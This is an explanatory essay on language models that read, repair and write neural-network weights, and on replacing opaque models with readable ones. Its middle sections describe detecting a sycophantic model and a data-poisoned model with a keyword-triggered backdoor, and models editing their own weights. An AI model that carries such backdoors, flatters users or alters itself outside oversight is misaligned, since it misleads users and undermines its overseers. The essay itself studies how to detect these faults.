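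Some of Claude's arithmetic was still impressive. Ahmed stopped training one network after three steps, and Claude inferred the number of steps from the weights and stored statistics. Certain layers keep a running variance that starts at 1. At each step, they multiply the old value by 0.9 and add a tenth of the newly measured variance. If the measured variances are small, three steps leave a value near 0.9³, or 0.729, which is close to the value in the file.

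Ahmed describes Claude's method as local arithmetic combined with knowledge of famous datasets. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because Ahmed ran most configurations only once. Claude also had no calculator, and it may be that no reader could follow 125,000 weights through several layers without one, so the study doesn't show what Claude could do with a calculator.

### Copying heads in language models

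*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) sorts the original experiments by what Astra was allowed to do. Astra worked directly from printed weights only on networks of about 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For every real language model, it wrote Python programs, and in some tests it could also run the network. Honnibal objects that presenting these results together suggests one deep ability, when Astra used quite different techniques. The programs may still be useful to an engineer, but human specialists already do this kind of analysis.

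The search for copying heads shows how good such analysis can be. An induction head helps a model continue repeated text. If "Zoe" appeared earlier and the current letter is another Z, the head attends to the letter that followed the first Z and makes "o" more likely. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the letter before it.

Apart from scaling, two matrix products determine what a head does:

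attention from x to y = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

what the head copies from y = (W_O W_V)y

Here x is the vector at the current position, y is the vector at an earlier one, and the four W matrices are the head's weights. An analyst can calculate both products without running the network. The eigenvalues of a product describe how it stretches or reverses particular directions. They are all positive for a matrix that doubles every vector and all negative for one that reverses every vector. Mostly positive eigenvalues in the second product are a sign that the head copies, because it then writes roughly what it reads. Multiplying the products of heads in different layers shows whether one head reads what another has written.

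Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of three small models that predict text letter by letter. Each model had about 7 million weights, and Kundu left out the layers that connect vectors to letters. In all 15 attempts, Claude formed these products, examined their spectra and compared the links between heads with those in random matrices. Kundu then compared Claude's answers with the heads' measured behaviour on repeated random text. Claude always named the main induction head, and every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out. On two of the three models, it often named weaker heads as well. It never found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, because it assumed that such heads exist only in the first layer.

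Elhage and colleagues published this method in 2021, and neither study's prompt mentioned it. Memory therefore played a large part here too, but it supplied a procedure instead of an answer. Relying on a remembered procedure is much safer because it can be applied to a network nobody has described, and the result depends on that network's weights.

When Kundu asked what language the same models had learned from, Claude answered "English" 15 times out of 15. Each model had learned from Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, or English. Claude had measured a clue, that the Python model used roughly three times as many distinct characters as the others, but still answered "English" for it. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's six correct answers on this question had confidences of only 0.48 to 0.62 among three candidates. Kundu gave Claude no candidates, which may explain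 some of the gap between Claude and Astra.

### Finding a bad model without knowing why it is bad

A sycophantic model agrees with its user even when the user is wrong. Kundu trained three pairs of small language models, with one model in each pair trained to answer correctly and the other to repeat the user's suggestion. Claude identified the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all six of its attempts, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its attempts. Claude looked for attention heads that were unusually good at copying answer labels such as "A" or "3".

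This success is narrow. Kundu had supplied the vocabulary and the layer that links it to the vectors, and about half of the multiple-choice questions used each kind of label, so much of what the sycophant did was copy labels. The two attempts on each pair also produced the same head, so they hardly count as independent, and three correct choices between two models happen by chance one time in eight. Astra's three successes with attention patterns are equally weak statistical evidence. Kundu's attention test confirmed none of the heads that Claude named from weights alone, though it could not directly check a claim about copying. It confirmed all six that Claude named after seeing attention patterns.

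Goworek and colleagues set a harder task. They gave Astra two language models as text files, each with 190 million weights, and no way to run code. One model had learned from poisoned training data to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra identified this model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoned data was present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when it came at the end, a score that guessing could produce.

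Astra's explanation was wrong both times. In the first case, it identified a few very rare tokens whose weights were trained in one model and apparently untouched in the other, and mistook them for the trigger. These tokens probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. An auditor could reasonably use such a result to decide which model to examine, but would still not know what to remove from it.

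### What this means for an unfamiliar model

Astra reads weights best when they follow an exact design. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested it on many unusual networks, allowing it to write Python and run each network up to 50 times. One network contained six hidden counters, and Astra had to calculate when each output would start to repeat. If one counter repeats every 4 steps and another every 6, both are back at the start after 12. The answers could exceed 10 trillion steps, but a single run showed only 1,024. Astra found the counters in the weights, solved the problem with the Chinese Remainder Theorem and passed all 20 cases without running the network.

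Astra passed all 60 reading tasks in which the weights were enough to determine the answer, sometimes with a stated statistical assumption. It passed 65 of the 126 tasks in which the answer depended on how a trained network behaved on real data that Astra couldn't see. In one task it had to match breeds of pet to the shuffled outputs of a classifier, and it passed 2 of 12 cases in the versions that supplied three breed names or none. It compared outputs by the similarity of their weights, so confusing one pair of look-alike breeds was enough to fail. Astra had passed an earlier version of this task four times in five, but those files contained traces of how the researchers had generated them, which the researchers later removed.

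These limits may change quickly. On 30 cases from the tasks where Astra had done worst, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29, while the earlier Astra passed 13. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) also found a wide spread between models on ten reading tasks that forbade running the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. The failures reported by Kundu and Ahmed all come from Claude Opus 5.5, so a stronger model might avoid some of them.

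Unlike the readers in these tests, the owner of a specialised model already knows what it is for and what each input means. A hospital with a risk model, for example, doesn't need a language model to guess either. It could instead ask which measurements have large weights and which the model doesn't use. It would have to allow for the measurements' units, since MountainCar's velocity had large weights only because its values were small. The hospital could also use Ahmed's relabelling as an easy test. If the staff shuffle the names of the inputs and the description still fits the old names, it came from general medical knowledge rather than the weights.

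Ms. Pac-Man is the closest case to a model whose quantities nobody has named, since Claude could find the important inputs but not say what they were. Finding out what they are requires watching the system run. For Breakout, Kundu recorded 3,000 steps of play and compared each byte of memory with the positions of objects on the screen. Byte 99 had a correlation of 1.000 with the ball's horizontal position.

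## Can a language model repair or write a network without training it?

A language model that can read weights can also propose new values for them. Takehi and colleagues tried this with a simulated car that had to back up before it could jump a ramp. The car's policy had learned to drive straight at the ramp, where the car stalled, and it failed in all 256 episodes. Astra received the policy's 171,664 weights and had to propose an edit without testing it. The edit changed about 6,000 of the weights (3.5%), and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Maier points out that the measurement is solid but covers only one task and one edit.

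### Two stuck policies

Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 two similar problems. In MountainCar, the engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Kundu rewarded a policy for every bit of progress to the right, so it learned to push right all the time and never reached the flag. In LunarLander, Kundu set no penalty for hovering and penalized coming to rest as heavily as crashing, which produced a lander that hovered until time ran out. Claude saw the weights, the simulator's source code and one recorded episode, but didn't know about the odd rewards. It made five attempts at each problem, again without testing anything.

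| Task | Success before | Success after, five edits | Weights changed by the best edit | Success of a standard hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0% | 99.9–100% | 1.5% | 100% |
| LunarLander, landing between the flags | 0% | 67.7–85.6% | 19.2% | 80.3% |

Claude correctly diagnosed that the car's policy always favoured pushing right, and that the lander's policy held vertical speed at zero and almost ignored altitude. Kundu checked the claim about the lander and found that one unit of vertical speed shifted the main engine's lead over the other actions by 27.7, while one unit of altitude shifted it by only 2.0. A repair could have made the lander respond more to altitude, but none of the edits did.

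All five MountainCar edits instead turned one hidden neuron into

tanh(1000v)

where v is the car's velocity and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At a velocity of 0.01, the neuron outputs tanh(10), which is almost exactly 1. At −0.01 it outputs almost exactly −1. Only speeds below about 0.003 give anything in between, so in practice the neuron detects which way the car is moving. A neuron in the next layer passes this signal on, and the output weights convert it into scores for the three actions:

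| Car is moving | Push left | No push | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −k | 0 | k |
| Left | k | 0 | −k |

The policy takes the action with the highest score, so it always pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, like a person pushing a swing. Each push adds energy until the car reaches the flag.

When the car is at rest, the three scores are equal and the biases determine the action. In four of the five edits, they sent the car left, which added about 11 steps on average, although Claude described it as a good opening. Moving left first also caused the only failure among those edits, in which the car reversed into the left wall and ran out of time.

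### Grafts and repairs

Kundu calls the edits "grafted controllers, not repairs". Four of the MountainCar edits disconnected all the other neurons from the output. One left them connected but gave the new rule a lead of 100, enough to outweigh them.

The LunarLander edits rebuilt a hand-written landing program that comes with Gymnasium, a library of standard control problems. The prompt mentioned this program in a single line, and Claude recalled the rest from memory. The program works out how much the lander needs to turn, A, and how much upward thrust it needs, H, and then picks an action with a chain of if-then rules. Claude replaced the chain with four scores:

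| Do nothing | One side engine | Main engine | Other side engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | H | −A |

When A = 0.3 and H = 0.1, a side engine has the highest score, so the lander turns. When A = 0.02 and H = 0.03, the lander does nothing. The edited networks chose the same action as the original program in 86–90% of the situations they encountered. Many of the differing choices were improvements, which is how three of the five edited networks outperformed the program.

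Translating such a program into working weights without a test is difficult, but it doesn't require understanding the receiving network. A graft also discards whatever else the network had learned. That didn't matter for a car that always pushed right, but it would be a serious loss for a policy that handled most situations well and failed in one. An owner who trusts the grafted rule everywhere could run it as ordinary code instead of using the network.

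Astra's edit to the car at the ramp is closer to a repair, because it overrides the trained network only where the policy failed. Astra added a separate path through a few neurons in each layer, which takes over to get the car across the ramp. The path then switches off, and the trained network drives the rest of the way. The edit didn't correct the computation that had made the car stall. One of Claude's MountainCar edits, which changed only 1.5% of the weights, has a similar design.

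### Writing a network from zeros

A language model can write a controller into an empty network as well as graft one onto a trained network. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the rules and source code of three small arcade games and asked it for complete sets of weights, without letting it play. They compared the resulting networks with policies trained with PPO for 500 million steps. Astra's Breakout network averaged 517.4 points against PPO's 25.3, because it calculated where the ball would land and moved the paddle there. Its Asterix network nearly matched PPO, with 53.2 points against 55.2, but its Seaquest network fell well short, with 53.1 against 88.9.

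Kundu's CartPole networks, which balance a pole on a moving cart, show how little such a controller can need. Each network has 4,610 weights, and in one of Claude's versions all but six are zero. They compute

s = 1.0 · position + 1.7 · speed + 19 · angle + 3.5 · rotation speed

and the cart moves right if s is positive and left if it is negative. Suppose the cart is still, at the centre, and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right. Then s is 0.95, so the cart moves right to get under the pole. If the pole is at the same angle but already swinging back at 0.5 radians per second, s is 0.95 − 1.75 = −0.8, and the cart moves left to slow the swing. Four of the six weights hold the numbers in the formula, and the other two carry s through the remaining layers. All three of Claude's attempts got the full score of 500.

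Claude took the formula from control engineering, where it is a textbook solution. Claude did much worse on Acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, which has to swing its tip above a line as fast as possible. No simple formula gives the fastest swing. Claude derived physically sensible rules that took 173 and 283 steps on average, whereas a PPO policy needed 91 after only 100,000 steps of training. On another attempt, Claude used up its 64,000-token limit without giving an answer.

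Claude's Breakout network relied on the same maps of Atari memory that Claude had remembered and used to help recognise the game. There is no published controller to recall for a protein model or a risk score, so what Claude can do by learning from tests matters more for such models.

### A few test runs

Kundu let Claude test its networks on Acrobot, LunarLander and Breakout. Each test ran the current weights for 32 episodes and returned scores and short recordings. Claude could use either 5 or 25 tests, and it could not search automatically over weights. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

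| Task | No tests, median attempt | 5 tests | 25 tests | PPO, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −283.4 | −84.8 | −83.2 | −76.4 |
| LunarLander | 251.3 | 266.9 | 277.4 | 266.1 |
| Breakout | 27.1 | 0.0 | 184.7 and 92.1 | 27.5 |

On Acrobot, both runs began with the motor pushing the wrong way and failed all 32 episodes. Claude noticed this in the recordings, worked out the right sign and got close to the trained policy. On LunarLander, Claude's networks agreed with the program it remembered about 90% of the time without tests, but after 25 tests they agreed 67% of the time and performed better. The largest gain came from hovering until the sideways drift had stopped.

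The Breakout runs with 25 tests are the most relevant to unfamiliar models. Claude used the recordings to work out which bytes give the ball's direction, and found a byte that was better for steering the paddle than the one it had remembered. In the run with five tests, the last test exposed a sign error. Claude fixed it but couldn't test the fix, and the final network never pressed the button that serves the ball. The best version Claude had tested in that run would have scored 31.7. Nearly every result with tests comes from a single run, so the exact scores could easily change in a repeat.

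### Go in 1.5 million weights

Another task in both studies was to produce a network that plays Go on a 9 × 9 board. The network has six hidden layers of 512 neurons and 1,480,274 weights in total. It receives three maps of the board (own stones, the opponent's stones and empty points) and scores each of the 81 points and passing.

Claude built it as a program that runs one step per layer. Some neurons copy the board forward. Another 81 each carry the running score of one point, and every layer adds bonuses and penalties to these scores. For example, a neuron outputs exactly 1 if a neighbouring group of enemy stones has only one free point left, so a move there captures it. Penalties can make a score negative, and ReLU would turn a score of −3 into 0, so Claude started every score at 100 or 200. With a start of 100, the −3 becomes 97, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and adding the same amount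 to every score doesn't change their order. At most 2% of the weights in any of these networks are non-zero.

The language models could test their networks in batches of games. The table gives the share of games the final networks won.

| Opponent | Astra, no tests | Astra, 50 tests | Claude, no tests | Claude, up to 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small PPO networks | 54–55% | 81–84% | 87.5–93.8% | 87.1–96.5% |
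| PPO network of equal size | 26–43% | 70–79% | 85.2% | 87.1% |

Astra's Go programming results are more impressive than Claude's, even though Claude's numbers are higher, because Claude's opponents were much weaker. The equal-sized network in the original study had trained on 20.5 million games, while Kundu's had trained on 0.71 million. A simple bot that captures whenever it can, and otherwise plays almost at random, won 42.2% of its games against Kundu's network. Astra's results also show a clear benefit from testing, which Claude's don't.

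Maier notes that neither the Go nor the Breakout work includes the obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code. Without it, nobody can tell whether putting the strategy into a network gained or lost anything. Maier also argues that compiling a known program into weights is a real skill, but is not evidence of understanding weights learned in training.

Writing a network's weights without training is harder when the task needs a lot of knowledge instead of a short procedure. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked language models to write networks that answer four-option science questions. The best network used a table of facts instead of a Transformer and reached 54.4% accuracy, while a small pretrained model finetuned on the questions reached 82.1%. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*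 combines writing weights with training. A program written by a language model fills 97% of the stored weights with statistics from a large text collection, and gradient descent trains the rest.

### Stopping a model from repeating itself

The best-known repair is of a trained language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. This small model reasons in writing before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics, and gave it access to the weights through Python and up to 50 batches of test runs.

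Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a piece of productive reasoning and a version that loops. It then computed a steering vector in the usual way, subtracting the average residual stream for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones. The loop direction, u, is this difference scaled to length 1.

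To make the change permanent, Astra edited the fixed vector w that each neuron writes into the residual stream. The number uᵀw measures how much of that vector points along the loop direction. Astra replaced w with

w − α(uᵀw)u

If the original amount is uᵀw = a, the new amount is a − αa = (1 − α)a, because u has length 1. With α = 1 the amount is zero, so the neuron no longer pushes the model towards looping. With α = 6 it is −5a, so the neuron pushes away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it.

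In two dimensions, let u be (1, 0) and w be (0.2, 0.7). Then a is 0.2. With α = 1 the neuron's vector becomes (0, 0.7), and with α = 6 it becomes (−1, 0.7). The second number, which is unrelated to looping, stays the same.

Astra tried several versions on two of the model's 24 layers, numbers 15 and 19, and measured accuracy on practice problems:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
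| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| All neurons, a random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The random direction, the most useful control here, hardly helped, so the gain depends on the particular direction Astra found. The final edit changed only the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote most strongly along u during looping text. Each writes a vector of 1,024 numbers, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

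The edit was small, but the run that produced it took 158 turns of conversation and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting through a service outage, according to *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026). Separate runs with 10 and 25 test batches reached only 12.3% and 14.1% on MATH-500. Astra had one run at each budget, so another attempt with 50 batches might also have failed. The researchers also did not compare the edit with ordinary finetuning, which might have fixed the loops with less work.

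### The same repair as a linear program

Astra found the loop direction in about 15 minutes and spent about eight hours deciding which neurons to change and by how much. Barry realised that choosing the changes is a standard optimisation problem.

Every edited vector changes by some multiple of u, so a layer's whole edit consists of u and one number per neuron. Call the list of numbers v. (This is a rank-one change, like the edits that ROME makes.) If h is the list of the neurons' activations at some token, the edit adds v · h times u to the residual stream. A good v makes v · h clearly negative at looping tokens and keeps it close to zero at productive ones. Barry therefore looked for the v that satisfies

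v · h ≤ −δ at looping tokens

−ε ≤ v · h ≤ ε at productive tokens

with the smallest possible value of |v₁| + |v₂| + … This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve reliably.

If two neurons have activations (2, 1) at a looping token and (0, 1) at a productive one, with δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the solution is v = (−0.5, 0). This shifts the looping token by −1 and leaves the productive token unchanged, without editing the second neuron. Minimising a sum of absolute values tends to produce such zeros, so the program determines which neurons to edit as well as how much to edit them. Real activations never allow every condition to hold, so Barry's version permits violations but penalises them.

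The linear program needed only eight neurons per layer. With Astra's loop direction, it changed 16,291 weights, an eighth as many as Astra's edit. The resulting model scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. When Barry replaced Astra's hand-written texts with the model's own answers, sorted by a simple repetition detector, the score was still 47.8%. Each linear program took about a minute to solve.

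The program replaced only part of the search, because Barry kept the two layers that Astra had chosen. Still, it shows that the diagnosis was the hard part. Once someone knows that looping has a direction in the residual stream and where to remove that direction, the remaining work doesn't need a language model.

### Another route through the output layer

Kundu repeated the experiment on the same model with Claude, giving it summaries of the model's activations along with the test results. Claude considered removing an internal direction but decided against it because looping answers also differ from finished ones in ordinary ways, such as problem difficulty. It edited the model's output instead.

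One part of its edit shrank all the model's output scores by the same factor. Language models choose each token at random, with probabilities that depend on

score / temperature

where temperature is a setting that users control. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Multiplying every score by 0.6 at a temperature of 0.6 therefore has the same effect on this ratio as setting the temperature to 1. If one token leads another by 1.8 points, the ratio at temperature 0.6 is 3, and the leading token is e³, or about 20, times as likely. After the edit it is only 6 times as likely. The edit also strengthens a penalty on reusing tokens, relative to the scores.

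The other part of the edit made "Wait", the word that began most loops, less likely. It also raised the score of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. To separate the two parts, Kundu tested the model with only the smaller scores. The table gives the results for the longest runs. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the limit |
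|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, unedited | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Original study, Astra's edit | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |
| Replication, unedited | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Replication, Claude's edit | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% |
| Replication, smaller scores only | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% |

The change in temperature accounts for 14.2 of the 51.4 points that Claude's edit gained on MATH-500, and for nearly all of its gain on IFEval. A user could have achieved those gains by changing the temperature setting. The other 37.2 points on MATH-500 come from Claude's edits to particular tokens. Astra's edit does not change the output layer, so it has no temperature component.

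With 10 batches of tests, Claude reached 51.4% on MATH-500, a higher score than Astra reached with 50 batches. Claude's edits reduced the share of answers with exact repetition from 89.7% to 7.1% in the longest run. But about a third of the answers still hit the token limit, because the model now kept reasoning without repeating itself.

Two quite different edits fixed the same fault. This fits the earlier finding, from work on facts in language models, that a successful edit at one place doesn't prove the behaviour came from there.

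### Removing an obstacle and adding an ability

In Kundu's tests, every MATH-500 answer that the unedited Qwen model finished was correct. Its score was low because it finished so few, and the edits mostly let it use mathematical ability it already had. The edited model also finished harder problems, so the share of finished answers that were correct fell, to 85.3% in the longest run.

Both studies checked this explanation on Gemma 3 270M, a small language model that rarely loops. If the language models could improve mathematical reasoning by editing weights, they should have been able to improve Gemma too. Astra's edits moved its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Claude's edit, which only changed the temperature, lowered the score from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

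Gemma is a single model, smaller than Qwen and different in other ways, so these failures don't prove that editing can never add an ability. The networks written from zeros did gain abilities, since they started empty and ended up able to balance a pole or play Go. In those cases the language model could supply a short procedure for the task. Nobody has a procedure for mathematical reasoning or protein folding that would fit into a few thousand weights.

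It therefore helps the owner of a specialised model to ask whether a fault looks like an obstacle. A policy that freezes in one situation, or a model whose output gets stuck at one value, might have a fault that a small edit can remove. A model that never learned to recognise a rare disease probably needs more training.

### Language models that edit themselves

In the experiments so far, a strong language model edited a much weaker network. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit itself. The model could run Python, read its activations and test its edits on practice problems, but it couldn't compute gradients. The researchers also blocked edits to the output layer and edits that only rescale a whole matrix, which ruled out the temperature trick that Claude had used.

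In one session, the model found that 96% of its finished answers were correct but that it often ran out of tokens before finishing. Its first edits, to late layers, made things worse, so it moved to layer 8. It computed the direction there that separates finished from unfinished answers and removed 5% of it, using Astra's formula with α = 0.05. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

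In another eight sessions, the model's edit was tested on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew the edit in five sessions and submitted it in three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, by adding 0.5 to one type of bias throughout the network. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after this edit, so this improvement too came at least partly from removing an obstacle.

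Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose from each submitted edit to the next. This is weaker evidence of cumulative progress than it sounds, because every session started from the original weights, and three unrelated edits would have rising accuracy by chance one time in six.

They also had the model repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix with very large random numbers, after which the copy solved none of the 200 test problems. The undamaged model did the editing, but it could read only the damaged weights. It compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model then capped extreme weights in the damaged matrix and 19 others, and accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Capping only the damaged matrix would have restored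 accuracy to 55.0%, so most of the remaining loss came from capping the 19 undamaged matrices.

The repair shrank the random numbers until they did little harm, but it didn't recover the lost values. The rest of the network worked well enough without those rows. The repair also helped on tasks with images, which the model hadn't used while making the edit. But the fault was unusually easy to find because it stood out in a simple measurement, whereas a mistake learned in training usually consists of weights of ordinary size.

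Smaller models from the same family couldn't do either task. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits. The models with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion model's accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, although each smaller model had only one session per task.

In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B edited its own weights over five rounds, each starting from the best model so far. In each round, it wrote eight candidate edits, often by contrasting its activations on problems it got right and wrong. The researchers scored the candidates on 500 hidden problems and kept the best one if it improved on the current model. Accuracy on these problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45% over four rounds and did not improve in the fifth. This figure probably overstates the improvement,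 because choosing the highest of eight scores favours lucky candidates. On 500 other problems that were not used to choose the edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, which is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

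## Can an opaque model be replaced by one that people can read and change?

The repairs described so far left most of each network unexplained. An owner who can't accept this can replace the network with a model that people can read in full, such as a short list of rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should use such models. The paper also considers a law that would forbid opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists.

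### Why not explain the opaque model?

An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin points out that a perfect imitation could replace the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. It may also match the outputs while using different inputs. In US data, for example, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an imitation of a model that predicts rearrest could match it fairly well by using race, even if the original never does.

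Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found a much shorter model in under a minute:

| Defendant | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Man aged 18–20 | Arrest within two years |
| Otherwise, aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| Otherwise, more than three prior offences | Arrest |
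| Everyone else | No arrest |

The two models had similar rates of both kinds of error on data from Broward County, Florida. The long form is also more likely to contain typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · (number of rules)

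With λ = 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, so CORELS uses theorems to skip most of them.

Readable models can also give probabilities. Another algorithm produced a scorecard that adds a point for each of a few facts, such as two or more prior arrests or release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. The printed risks follow the formula

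risk of arrest within three years = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A judge can see that the scorecard leaves out the seriousness of the current charge and take it into account.

But COMPAS is a poor stand-in for an idiosyncratic learned model. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed it by hand, and it is opaque because its owner keeps the formula secret. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain how it worked. One team instead entered a readable model that predicted defaults as well as the black boxes.

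### When a simple model is likely to exist

Rudin's explanation for such results starts from the many models that fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

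all models f with error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

where θ is the loss of accuracy that the analyst will tolerate. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 21% or less.

The larger this set is, the better the chance that it contains a simple model. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this by treating the simple models as a random sample of all the models under consideration. If a share r of all models is in the Rashomon set, the chance that at least one of n simple models is in it is about

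1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 500 simple models, this probability is 99.3% when r is 1%, but only 5% when r is 0.01%. Semenova and colleagues concede that real simple models aren't a random sample, so they also prove a more realistic version. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it and that close models have similar errors. A big enough region of good models must then include a simple one.

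Noise in the outcomes tends to enlarge the set of near-best models. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, so no model can predict perfectly, and a very flexible one will fit chance patterns in the training data. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), the analyst then usually sees poor results on new data and switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share is close to the best. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that go back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The simple model also let the power company's engineers spot errors in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions.

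The Rashomon argument is much weaker where the input determines the answer. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that this is why very complex networks dominate vision and language. The input also determines the best move in a chess position and, to a large extent, the shape of a protein. The argument therefore offers little hope of a short replacement for AlphaZero or Boltz-2, but much more hope of one for a hospital's risk score. Simple models can still work when the input determines the answer. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that almost any method does well on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

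Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy test of whether to look for a readable model. An analyst can run several standard methods, and if they all perform about equally well on new data, the search is probably worthwhile. Newer tools can then list the candidates. PRAXIS, which Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, finds almost all the good small decision trees for a dataset, using far less time and memory than earlier methods. A doctor, for example, could choose the tree that best agrees with medical knowledge.

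That choice matters because equally accurate models can give the same patient different scores. The data don't show which score is right.

### One curve for each input

An additive model is more flexible than a scorecard and still readable. To predict whether a patient will die, it might compute

log odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Training fits a separate curve f to each input, and anyone can plot the curves. A linear model allows only straight lines, which Rudin considers too simple for most medical and criminal-justice problems. The risk of rearrest, for example, should fall with age and then level off. The prediction is exactly the sum of the values on the curves, so the plots are the model itself and not an approximation of it.

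In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues used a model of this kind, with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs, to predict deaths from pneumonia and help decide which patients needed hospital care. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. This pattern was real, because hospitals had treated these patients so intensively that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would have withheld the care that had kept patients with asthma alive.

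Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. In the 1990s, researchers working with the same data had found the asthma pattern in a set of learned rules. They rejected a more accurate neural network because it had probably learned the pattern too and might have learned others that nobody could see.

A doctor can correct the curve in an additive model. GAM Changer, an editor that Zijie Wang, Caruana and colleagues presented in 2022, displays each curve. The user can select part of a curve and move it up or down, flatten it, or force it to keep rising. The program shows how each change affects accuracy overall and for the selected patients, and keeps a history of the edits.

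If a patient's risk without asthma is 10% and the asthma term is −1, the model gives an otherwise identical patient with asthma a risk of 3.9%. Setting the term to zero returns that patient's risk to 10% and changes nobody else's score. The effect of this edit is known exactly in advance, whereas ROME's edits to a language model can spill over onto other facts.

The repair can still fail if another input carries the same information. Suppose that the records also say who uses an inhaler, and that in these data everyone with asthma has one and nobody else does. Training can then divide the −1 between the two terms in any proportion without changing a single prediction:

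| Asthma term | Inhaler term | Risk before the edit | Risk after setting the asthma term to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 3.9% | 10% |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 0 | −1 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

In the last row, the asthma curve looks harmless, so the doctor would not notice a problem. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would not help either, because the inhaler term would take over the whole effect. Real inputs seldom overlap so completely, but a partial overlap can undo part of a repair. GAM Changer therefore shows which other inputs are correlated with the one the user is editing.

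Zero may also be wrong. Asthma probably makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors can't tell from the records by how much if nearly all these patients received intensive care. The doctor has to choose the value using other evidence, and the corrected model may look slightly less accurate on the old data.

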